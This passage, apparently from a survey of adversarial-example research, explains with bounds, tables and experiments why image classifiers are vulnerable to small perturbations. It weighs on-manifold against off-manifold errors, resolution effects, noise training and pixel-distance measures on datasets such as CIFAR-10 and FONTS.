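average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: a normal variable stays less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean with probability p. The theorem itself gives only the order of magnitude, but Gilmer and colleagues checked the formula against simulated caps and found a close match. The last two columns below use the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and an ImageNet photograph, on a sphere of radius 1:

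| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.094 | 0.013 |

Improving robustness by doubling the first distance, from 0.104 to 0.208, would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and a badly shaped boundary could put errors much closer. Gilmer and colleagues therefore trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the limit, so the nearest errors could not have been much farther away unless the networks made fewer of them.

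On this account, on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, and the question is why the network makes any errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that such an error would show no sign of tampering. Most errors on the sphere lie near correctly classified points, whether or not an attacker found them.

### A boundary that can be calculated exactly

A second type of network makes it possible to see how a tiny error rate coexists with a badly distorted boundary. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid:

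α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is the input after a rotation. If the sum is below 1, the network assigns the point to the inner sphere. At the point where the first axis meets the inner sphere, z₁ is 1 and the sum is α₁. Where the axis meets the outer sphere, the sum is 1.3² × α₁. The classifier is therefore perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1.

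The network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. Gilmer and colleagues estimate this second network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰ (a histogram in the same paper gives 394 coefficients outside the range and a rate of 10⁻¹¹).

A hypothetical example shows why the wrong coefficients cause so few errors on average. Suppose 250 coefficients are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4, so all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group, which gives a sum of about 0.8, below the threshold of 1. An error requires at least three-quarters of the squared length to be in the first group, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷. But an attacker can produce this imbalance by moving a typical point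 a distance of only 0.26 along the sphere.

Training can even make a perfect decision boundary worse. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, the average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. This can happen because greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, while errors on points that almost never occur barely affect it.

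### Theorems for other data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extended the argument to images made by a generator, a function that turns d independent normal random numbers into an image. They assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version, changing its input by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If the classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, the share of images within a distance η of another generated image with a different predicted class is at least

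1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η² / 2L²).

For η = 2L, this is 83 percent. If images are scaled to have the same average length as the generator's inputs, their average length is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of size 2 is then 20 percent of that length for d = 100 and 2 percent for d = 10,000.

The theorem counts any change in the predicted class, so it applies to perfect classifiers too. If the classifier is a person, the person sees the new class, so the altered image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if small perturbations don't fool human vision, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many inputs.

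They also prove a link between on-manifold and unrestricted attacks. Suppose no on-manifold change shorter than r can fool a classifier, and we modify the classifier to replace each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it. If an attacker moves a generated image by t, the result is at most t from its nearest generated image, which is therefore at most 2t from the original. Fooling the modified classifier thus takes a perturbation of at least r/2. In principle, then, if we can find the nearest generated image, we can make a classifier's robustness to unrestricted attacks at least half the original's robustness to on-manifold attacks.

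Real networks had much more off-manifold weakness than that. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 inputs on CIFAR-10 and attacked classifiers on its images. The table gives the perturbation length, as a fraction of image length, that was enough to fool a quarter of the images:

| | On-manifold attack | Unrestricted attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
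| VGG network | 0.0048 | 0.00023 | 21 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.0059 | 0.00020 | 30 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.0083 | 0.0020 | 4 |

Adversarial training made the unrestricted perturbation ten times larger but the on-manifold one only 1.4 times larger. This fits the view that ordinary networks have large avoidable weaknesses off the manifold and smaller ones on it. Even the best on-manifold figure is a twelfth of the theoretical limit, so the theorem doesn't explain how fragile these networks are.

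Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dispensed with the generator and proved a result for the whole cube of possible images. Take any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an image that the classifier puts in another class, with probability at least

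1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has 2πε² in the exponent, an error that a later paper corrected.) U is the class's highest probability density, where a uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. If the class is uniformly distributed and ε = 1, the probability is over 99 percent. A distance of 1 is very short in 3,072 dimensions, where the cube's diagonal is about 55.

Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could escape the theorem by labelling most of the cube "don't know". An attacker could still push images into that region, making the classifier less useful.

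### The assumption of spread-out data

Each of these results assumes that the data are spread out, whether evenly over a sphere, evenly enough over the cube to keep U small, or over many generator inputs. Even a small departure from evenness can leave the cube result with no guarantee. Suppose the images in a class always have eight particular values, out of 3,072, in the upper half of their range, and are otherwise spread evenly. Then U is 2⁸ = 256, and for ε = 1 the guaranteed probability falls below zero. If images lie exactly on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite.

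Gilmer and colleagues found that no version of their rule holds for all classifiers of handwritten digits. They took the direction in which MNIST images vary most and marked the 1 percent of images farthest along it as errors. The average distance from an image to this error region was 6.59. For an ordinarily trained network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. For an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4 percent, it was about 5.0. Ordinary training therefore leaves digits more vulnerable than the test error requires.

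The intrinsic dimension also limits how much the sphere argument can explain. If a class of CIFAR-10 photographs has roughly 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, a 20-dimensional sphere is a better comparison. With an error rate of 1 percent on that sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be as large as about 0.5, over a third of the distance between two random points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

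Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out when a robust classifier can exist. If a classifier withstands perturbations of length ε on all but a fraction δ of the data, at least one class must have all but a fraction δ of its probability inside a region of volume at most C × exp(−nε), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. Robustness therefore requires at least one class to be concentrated in an exponentially small part of the space. Concentration is sufficient for a robust classifier to exist if each class also stays more than 2ε away from the regions of the others, apart from a small share of exceptions. Without this separation it isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region.

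One of Pal and colleagues' examples is again on the sphere, with the first class in a cap of radius 0.1 and the second spread evenly over the rest. If the first class were also spread evenly over its cap, then in 500 dimensions practically all of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge, and a tiny perturbation could move those points across. Pal and colleagues instead concentrate the first class towards the centre, so that distances from the centre are uniform between 0 and 0.1. A perturbation of 0.01 can then move only a tenth of the class across the edge, and a flat boundary there is robust. This is consistent with the inevitability theorems because their guarantees are vacuous for such data.

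### Resolution and real images

Enlarging digits did not make Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier visibly easier to fool. Similarly, Shafahi and colleagues prove that when every pixel of a digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the best possible classifier withstands perturbations with exactly b times the Euclidean length, which is the same change per pixel. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost as many. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, and they attribute the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

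Duplicating pixels adds no detail, though. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank large images, which changes the dimension but keeps the subject the same. They used VegSeed (4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes), and ResynthDB (17,411 AI-generated images sorted by which of ten generators made them).

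They first measured how much of the cube each class occupies. They enclosed a class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

A larger λ means a smaller box relative to the number of dimensions. As image size increased from 32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, this increase is equivalent to shrinking the typical side of the box from 45 to 5 percent of the pixel range.

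The exact figures are uncertain. The method needs more images per class than there are values in each image, and a 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 values, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated up to 100 flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of each original. These copies may not cover the real variety of a class. The box around the whole VegSeed collection also shrank, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31, which means that much of the shrinkage has nothing to do with differences between classes. The main conclusion still holds, because for perturbations of the size that fooled their networks, the cube theorem would guarantee nothing even if λ were 100 times smaller.

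The theorem's premise therefore fails for these images, and fails by more as resolution rises. Attacks nevertheless became easier by the study's measure, the mean squared change per pixel value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and four conditions: no defence, adversarial training, and two ways of cleaning the input. For each network they found the smallest mean squared change that fooled 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their results for the most robust network at each resolution into a typical change per value and an L2 length:

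| Collection | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2/255 | 0.5/255 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB. The total L2 length of the perturbation rose, so attacks did not become easier by that measure. But it rose by a factor of at most 2.6, whereas just duplicating pixels would have raised it by a factor of 6.25.

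One of the four architectures resizes every image to 224 by 224 before processing it, but it also needed smaller changes per value at higher resolutions, so the trend doesn't depend on giving the network itself a larger input.

Steering an image into a particular wrong class was slightly harder than causing any error. At 64 by 64 pixels, it took about 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change, so the change was roughly twice as long. At 400 by 400, the mean squared change was 2.3 times as large for VegSeed, 2.6 times for Food-30 and 3.9 times for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that, for spread-out data, the extra length needed stays bounded as the dimension grows.

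They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks. The localisation they measured is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient. They did not test whether the classes are far enough apart, and they consider such a test intractable for real images. Their attacks could also move in any direction, so the errors need not lie on the manifold. Higher resolution adds many off-manifold directions, and in the linear example with untrained weights, the change per value is smaller when there are more of these directions. The trend therefore fits errors off the manifold at least as well as errors on it.

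## Experiments on images whose manifold is known

The experiments on image resolution could not show whether the attacks left the data manifold, because nobody has an exact description of the manifold of photographs. Lenses and compression alter photographs in different ways, so it is unclear which faint patterns count as natural. The correct label can also be unclear, as with an ImageNet photograph that shows both a dog and a pile of cherries.

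When a program generates synthetic images from lists of numbers, called latent variables, the manifold is the set of images the program can generate. Researchers can measure an adversarial example's distance from the manifold by searching for the closest image in that set. They can also attack the latent variables instead of the pixels, which keeps every altered image on the manifold. For some tasks, the program can also compute each image's true label.

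### Letters in a thousand typefaces

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They drew each letter in each typeface 112 times with random transformations, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers determine each transformation: two for position, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. For any one letter in one typeface, the manifold is therefore a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

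Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 of these images. They attacked 1,000 test images using projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, stopping each attack as soon as the predicted letter changed. To measure each adversarial example's distance from the manifold, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and adjusted the six numbers until the drawn image was as close as possible to the example. The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the distance was about the length of the perturbation, the largest value it can have. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold at nearly a right angle.

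Their explanation is that training brings the loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold around an image. Let g be the expected loss and x′ a nearby point on the manifold. Then

0 = g(x′) − g(x) = ∇g · (x′ − x),

where the gradient ∇g is taken at some point between x and x′. As x′ approaches x, the difference x′ − x becomes a direction along the manifold, so the gradient at x is perpendicular to all such directions. An attack that follows the gradient then starts by leaving the manifold at a right angle. The assumption is only approximately true, because the same networks also make errors on the manifold.

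### Random perturbations are nearly perpendicular too

As with the concentric circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, a random perturbation would give almost the same measurement. On average, a random direction in 784 dimensions has 6/784 of its squared length along a given six-dimensional flat surface, or about 0.8 percent. The rest is perpendicular, so the distance from the surface is

√(1 − 6/784) ≈ 0.996

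times the length of the perturbation, and the angle is about 85 degrees. Even if adversarial perturbations had ten times this on-manifold share, their distance from the surface would still be 96 percent of their length.

Random perturbations leave the manifold just as steeply as adversarial ones of the same length but fool networks far less often, so the angle can't explain the errors. A better test is to compare attacks restricted to the manifold with unrestricted ones.

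### Valid on-manifold adversarial examples

An attack along the manifold can change what the image shows. If it turns a handwritten 5 into a 6, a classifier that answers 6 is right. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y as a perturbed version x̃ on the manifold for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

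Here f(x̃) is the classifier's prediction, and p is the true probability of each class under the distribution that generates the data. Suppose one class always lies at 0 and the other always at 0.1. Moving a point from 0 to 0.1 doesn't create an adversarial example, even though the step is small, because every point at 0.1 belongs to the second class.

Stutz and colleagues use this definition to dispute an argument by Tsipras and others that accuracy and robustness must conflict. In the toy data for that argument, the attacker can change a feature from the typical value for one class to the typical value for the other. The altered point is then more likely to belong to the other class, so it isn't a valid adversarial example under this definition. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions may lead to different conclusions.

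On the FONTS dataset, the on-manifold attack kept the letter and typeface fixed and changed only the transformation applied to them. This also produced errors, but they were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. As the training set grew and test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except against adversarially trained networks.

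On-manifold errors are linked to test error almost by definition, because any on-manifold adversarial example could have appeared in the test set. The result for ordinary attacks is more informative. Extra data made the networks more accurate on the manifold but left them about as vulnerable off it, as one would expect if training does little to constrain the networks' slopes in off-manifold directions.

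For one type of network, the success rate stayed close to 100 percent throughout, which left little room to see a difference. However, Stutz and colleagues reached the same conclusion on photographs of faces, where they also measured the average size of the perturbations.

Training with on-manifold adversarial examples, which on FONTS are the hardest shifts, shears and rotations, improved test accuracy, especially with few training images, but gave no extra protection against ordinary attacks. Ordinary adversarial training did, but those networks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normally trained networks.

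### Digits, clothes and faces

Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiments on EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces to classify as male or female). The manifolds of these images are unknown, so the team had to approximate them.

On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues took the 50 images nearest to each adversarial example and measured the example's distance from the flat surface that passes through the original image in the directions of those neighbours. This distance was again about the length of the perturbation. A random perturbation would also move the image away from the surface, by about 97 percent of the perturbation's length. Stutz and colleagues note that the calculation can't be used for detection, because it requires the original image, which a detector wouldn't have.

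To make on-manifold attacks, they trained a separate generator with ten latent variables on each class. These attacks made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The attacks again succeeded less often as test error fell, although this trend was less clear on Fashion-MNIST. On CelebA the generators were poor, and most of the altered faces looked unrealistic.

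Using a separate generator for each class keeps the class fixed during an attack. When one generator covered all classes, the attacks often produced images of another class, even with a smaller budget. Training on the images from these attacks slightly reduced test accuracy.

The measured rate of on-manifold errors also depends on the attack. *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, plots success rates on EMNIST of up to roughly 3 percent for projected gradient descent under an L2 budget and roughly 50 to 60 percent for an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The second attack penalises large changes to the latent variables but doesn't cap them, so it can move farther. Budgets for latent variables and pixels also have different units, which makes it hard to say how much rarer on-manifold errors are.

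### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a task that allows a better comparison. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program generates the curve by combining 300 sine waves, set by 1,200 random numbers, and computes 100 points along it. The program checks whether the path through these points crosses itself, then shades each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point. The image depends only on where the 100 points are, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600.

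Each class in FONTS has its own manifold, while the curves of both classes lie on one manifold. The program can recompute a curve's true label after any change, so Kindermans and Staats did not have to limit how far an attack could move it.

ResNet-34, a standard network, classified 98.75 percent of new images correctly after training on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet, with each used only once. With about 33,000 training images, the same design reached only 89.35 percent, so the task isn't trivial.

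The on-manifold attack used projected gradient descent on the latent variables, with nine budgets. The most effective budget reduced accuracy to 94.8 percent. Larger budgets reduced accuracy less, because big changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify. An attack on the pixels reduced accuracy to 12.86 percent with a perturbation of L2 length 0.15. That is a typical change of about 0.6/255 per pixel, which is very hard to see.

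The 94.8 percent figure is an upper limit, like any measured robust accuracy. An attacker who chose the best of the nine budgets for each image would produce the same or lower accuracy. Even so, the gap between 94.8 and 12.86 percent is much stronger evidence for off-manifold weakness than the angles on FONTS.

Kindermans and Staats also measured how difficult the misclassified images were. They used a second network, trained on a different family of curves, to guide each image along the manifold until its true label changed. The distance moved is an upper limit on the image's distance to the true boundary between the classes. About 6 percent of all images were within the smallest distance tested, compared with 53 percent of the images that the network got wrong without an attack. Many of these misclassified images showed a crossing that is hard for a person to spot. The errors from the on-manifold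 attack were closer to the boundary than typical images but farther than ordinary test errors.

The images misclassified after the pixel attack were no closer to the boundary than typical images. The network missed large, obvious loops, even though the attack had barely changed the images.

### Training with noise

If attacks succeed by leaving the manifold, training on images around it should help. Kindermans and Staats retrained the network with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. The noise vector has a length of about 4.8, or 32 times that of the pixel attack. Retraining raised accuracy under that attack from 12.86 to 92.84 percent, removing 92 percent of the errors. The remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary test errors, so most were on difficult images.

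The earlier linear example suggests how this works. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the unused directions took more than 200,000 steps to shrink the untrained weights to a tenth of their size. Because the rate of shrinkage is proportional to the variance of the noise, a standard deviation of 0.08 would shrink them as much in only about 3,500 steps.

Kindermans and Staats compare the method to inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that the attacked images lie well inside it. But in 3,600 dimensions, nearly all noisy copies of an image are at a distance between 4.6 and 5.0 from the original, and almost none are within 0.15. Training therefore rarely includes images like the attacked ones, and the network has to generalize to them from much noisier images.

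Stutz and colleagues found that training on random perturbations did not help on FONTS or EMNIST. The perturbations were probably too small relative to the attack, since they were on the scale of the attack's own budget. Stutz and colleagues also had far fewer training images.

Noise training can also leave errors that random noise almost never hits. Kindermans and Staats cite a theorem by Gilmer, Ford and others from 2019, which applies the isoperimetric argument to noise. If a network misclassifies a share q of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is at most

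−0.08 × Φ⁻¹(q)

away, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 and q below one half. To have no errors within 0.15, the network may misclassify at most about 3 percent of the noisy copies. To have none within 0.30, it may misclassify at most about 1 in 11,000.

Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels made the defence less effective. The images then have four times as many pixels, so the same change per pixel has twice the L2 length:

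| Test | Accuracy, 60 × 60 | Accuracy, 120 × 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Strongest on-manifold attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Pixel attack after noise training, about 0.6/255 per pixel | 92.84% | 88.52% |

If the L2 length stays at 0.15, the noise-trained network does better at the higher resolution, reaching 96.50 percent. Kindermans and Staats attribute the weaker results at equal change per pixel to the growing volume around the manifold, which takes more and more data to cover. They don't expect the method to work at arbitrarily high resolutions.

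Without noise training, the network also became more vulnerable to pixel attacks at the higher resolution, while on-manifold errors became rarer. So for the curves, the growing vulnerability comes from images off the manifold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not establish this for photographs.

The noise experiment doesn't rule out the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed, because noise also hides faint patterns that help predict the class. Training with noise didn't remove every off-manifold weakness either. Attacks on the original network spread a checkerboard pattern across the image, while attacks on the noise-trained network concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve. But when Kindermans and Staats split these more focused attacks into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the effect still came from the off-manifold part.

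### When on-manifold errors are common

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found that on-manifold errors can be common in computer-generated images of three-dimensional objects. They rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories, with camera and lighting settings drawn from known ranges. They then searched within those ranges for small changes to the camera that caused an error. ResNet18 failed this way on 71 percent of the images it had classified correctly, after an average change of 1.83 percent in the camera settings.

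The networks in this study were much less accurate than the one trained on curves, and the more accurate ones generally resisted the search better:

| Network | Test accuracy | Images with an on-manifold error nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% |

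This agrees with the link Stutz and colleagues found between on-manifold errors and test error. Both kinds of error are rare with 66 million simple curves and common with half a million images of complex objects.

Madan and colleagues attribute the errors to images lying close to the true boundaries between classes. They tested this on simpler data, points spread evenly inside two separate boxes, because the boundary between two kinds of rendered object is too hard to define. The errors formed a continuous region near the edge of a class, as their explanation predicts.

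The boxes also show that on-manifold robustness can require more data than high test accuracy does. Networks with over 99 percent test accuracy still misclassified a point near almost every correctly classified one until the training set passed a critical size. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased that size almost a hundredfold. In 500 dimensions, 10 million training points were not enough to make the networks robust.

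The starting weights mattered too. Madan and colleagues retrained a robust network for the 20-dimensional data. The search succeeded on 8 percent of points when they used fresh training data, but on 99 percent when they used new random starting weights. The networks had the same design and amount of data.

These results resemble those on the concentric spheres, where a network with no observed test errors still had on-manifold errors near almost every point. In both cases, the data spread evenly through nearly all the available dimensions. The spheres have one off-manifold direction at each point and the boxes have none, so an attacker gains little or nothing by leaving the manifold. The curves have at least 3,400 off-manifold directions, and the network is vulnerable mainly in those directions.

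Madan and colleagues used a gradient-free search because gradient-based attacks miss on-manifold errors in low dimensions. That weakness may be why the experiments on spheres found no errors in few dimensions. The attack on the curves also used gradients, so it may have missed some errors too.

### Differences between synthetic images and photographs

Synthetic images fit the off-manifold explanation unusually well. Kindermans and Staats scale and centre every curve to stay at least a tenth of the image's width from the edges. Their shading formula makes the outer four rows and columns on each side practically black in every training image. These pixels make up a quarter of the image, and the training data barely constrain how a classifier responds to changes in them. EMNIST digits also have constant background pixels, but photographs generally vary at every pixel, so a network trained on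 photographs may have learned its off-manifold slopes from the data. Experiments on EMNIST and the curves cannot rule this out.

Kindermans and Staats could generate as many correctly labelled images as they needed, whereas photographs are limited in number and some could reasonably be given more than one label. They report that when other researchers tried similar noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it was much less effective. They expect that more and cleaner photographs would make noise training somewhat more effective but would not eliminate adversarial examples.

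Salvatore and colleagues found evidence of a large off-manifold weakness in a network trained on photographs. They sampled inputs that CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, accepted as "a photo of a bedroom". By one measure of dimension, these inputs varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave a similar result. CLIP therefore accepts a huge range of inputs that are not photographs of bedrooms. However, an adversarial example must be close to a real photograph, and these inputs need not be, so the measurement does not show how many adversarial examples of photographs lie off the manifold.

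## Measuring distance from the data in image space

For letters and curves drawn by a program, researchers could search for the closest image that the program can draw. No program generates every natural photograph, so researchers need a substitute to measure how far a photograph has moved from the data. They could use the distance to the nearest training image, the position relative to the training set as a whole, the density under a generative model, or the distance between a network's internal features. To detect adversarial examples, the measure must place them farther from the data than new, unaltered photographs.

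### Distance between pixels

The simplest measure is the L2 distance from an image x to the nearest image in the training set T:

d(x, T) = the smallest value of ‖x − z‖₂ over all z in T.

Let z be the training image nearest to x. By the triangle inequality, no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined, so the perturbed image x + δ is at most ‖x − z‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂ from z. The perturbation can therefore raise d by no more than its own length. The same argument in reverse, from the perturbed image back to the original, shows that it can't lower d by more than that either:

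|d(x + δ, T) − d(x, T)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

On CIFAR-10, an attack with a budget of 8/255 therefore can't change an image's distance from the training data by more than 1.74.

New photographs are much farther from the training data than that. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, report the mean squared difference between held-out CIFAR-10 images and their nearest training images, which corresponds to a distance of about 9.9 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, gives distances between training images, apparently for pixel values from 0 to 255, so the table divides them by 255. The figure for the smallest perturbation that fools an ordinary network comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive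 Boundary Attack* (2019).

| CIFAR-10 images | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Original to nearest adversarial example, ordinary network, average | 0.21 |
| Usual L2 budget | 0.5 |
| Longest perturbation at 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Closest two training images | 2.7 |
| New image to nearest training image | 9.9 |
| Two training images, average | 19.0 |
| Two images of random noise | 22.6 |

A perturbation of 1.74 adds 18 percent to a distance of 9.9 only if it points directly away from the nearest training image. An attack aims at the classifier's boundary and has no reason to do that. If the perturbation is perpendicular to the line between the two images, the new distance is

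√(9.9² + 1.74²) ≈ 10.05,

an increase of 1.5 percent. For the average minimal perturbation of 0.21, the increase is about 0.02 percent. Differences between ordinary photographs would swamp either change.

Adversarial examples are not close to the training images of the wrong class either. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images, about seven times the budget of 8/255. An adversarial example made from a test image within that budget therefore differs from every training image of its predicted class by at least 0.189 (about 48/255) in some pixel value.

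Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the closest class withstands every perturbation up to r. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r would be 0.106, or 27/255. The proof assumes knowing the distance to every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, a new photograph of a ship can be closer to the nearest aeroplane, 0.22 away, than to the nearest ship. L-infinity distance is also a crude guide to similarity, because it depends only on the pixel value that differs most. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) notes that it is nearly always close to 1, the maximum, between ordinary images.

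### Small shifts

Some harmless changes move an image much farther than an attack does. If the left half of a 32 by 32 image is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel completely changes a column of 32 pixels in all three colours. The L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, which is about as far as a new photograph is from its nearest training image. Photographs have softer edges, but a one-pixel shift still moves them by more than 1.74, the maximum for an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel value, if neighbouring pixel values typically differ by more than 8/255.

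Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, cropped a 28-by-28-pixel window from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then shifted the window diagonally by one to four pixels. In the examples they show, a two-pixel shift was enough to make the image's nearest neighbour a different photograph. They point out that this becomes more likely as the dataset grows. *δ-CLUE* (2021) reports a similar problem for handwritten digits shifted by five pixels, whether distance is measured between pixels or between latent codes.

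Robustness to bounded pixel changes doesn't imply robustness to small rotations and shifts. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) tried 300 combinations of a slight rotation and shift on each image and kept the most damaging one. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks had 56.6 percent accuracy under a standard L-infinity attack but only 18.5 percent under the rotations and shifts, compared with 25.9 percent for an ordinary network. Training on the rotations and shifts instead raised accuracy under them to about 82 percent but left accuracy under L-infinity attacks at zero.

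A threshold on pixel distance would thus flag a picture that had moved slightly before it flagged most adversarial examples.

### Concentration of distances

In high-dimensional spaces, the nearest and farthest points can be almost equally far away. For two random points in the cube of possible images, each coordinate adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance. The average distance grows as √(D/6), where D is the number of dimensions, but the standard deviation of the distance stays close to 0.24 for any large D. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all pairs are between 22.1 and 23.1 apart. Of 50,000 random points, the nearest to a typical new point would be about 21.7 away and the farthest about 23.5.

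Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) showed in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1 as the dimension grows, if the variance of the distance divided by the square of its mean tends to zero. Independent coordinates of similar size satisfy this condition, because their contributions to the distance average out.

Pixels in a photograph are not independent. In the extreme case of uniform grey images, which vary only in brightness b, the distance between two images is √D × |b₁ − b₂|, where D is the number of pixels. Adding pixels multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the ratios between distances stay the same. Photographs fall between this case and random noise. On CIFAR-10, the nearest training image is about half as far away as an average one, so nearest neighbours carry some information.

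Low intrinsic dimension reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For n points spread over a d-dimensional surface, the distance to the nearest one shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). If d = 20, halving that distance takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many images, and reducing it from 9.9 to 1.74 would take about 10¹⁵ times as many.

Distance to the training set is a poor substitute for distance to the manifold, because the gaps between training images can be much larger than a perturbation that leaves the manifold. Suppose a new photograph lies on a nearly flat part of the manifold, 9.9 from its nearest training image, and a perturbation moves it perpendicular to the manifold. Its distance to the manifold rises from 0 to 1.74, but its distance to the training set rises only from 9.9 to 10.05.

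### The convex hull of the training set

One can compare a new image with the convex hull of the training set instead of with single training images. The hull contains every weighted average of the training images with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Many accounts of machine learning assume that classifiers interpolate, meaning that they work inside the hull, and that they become unreliable outside it.

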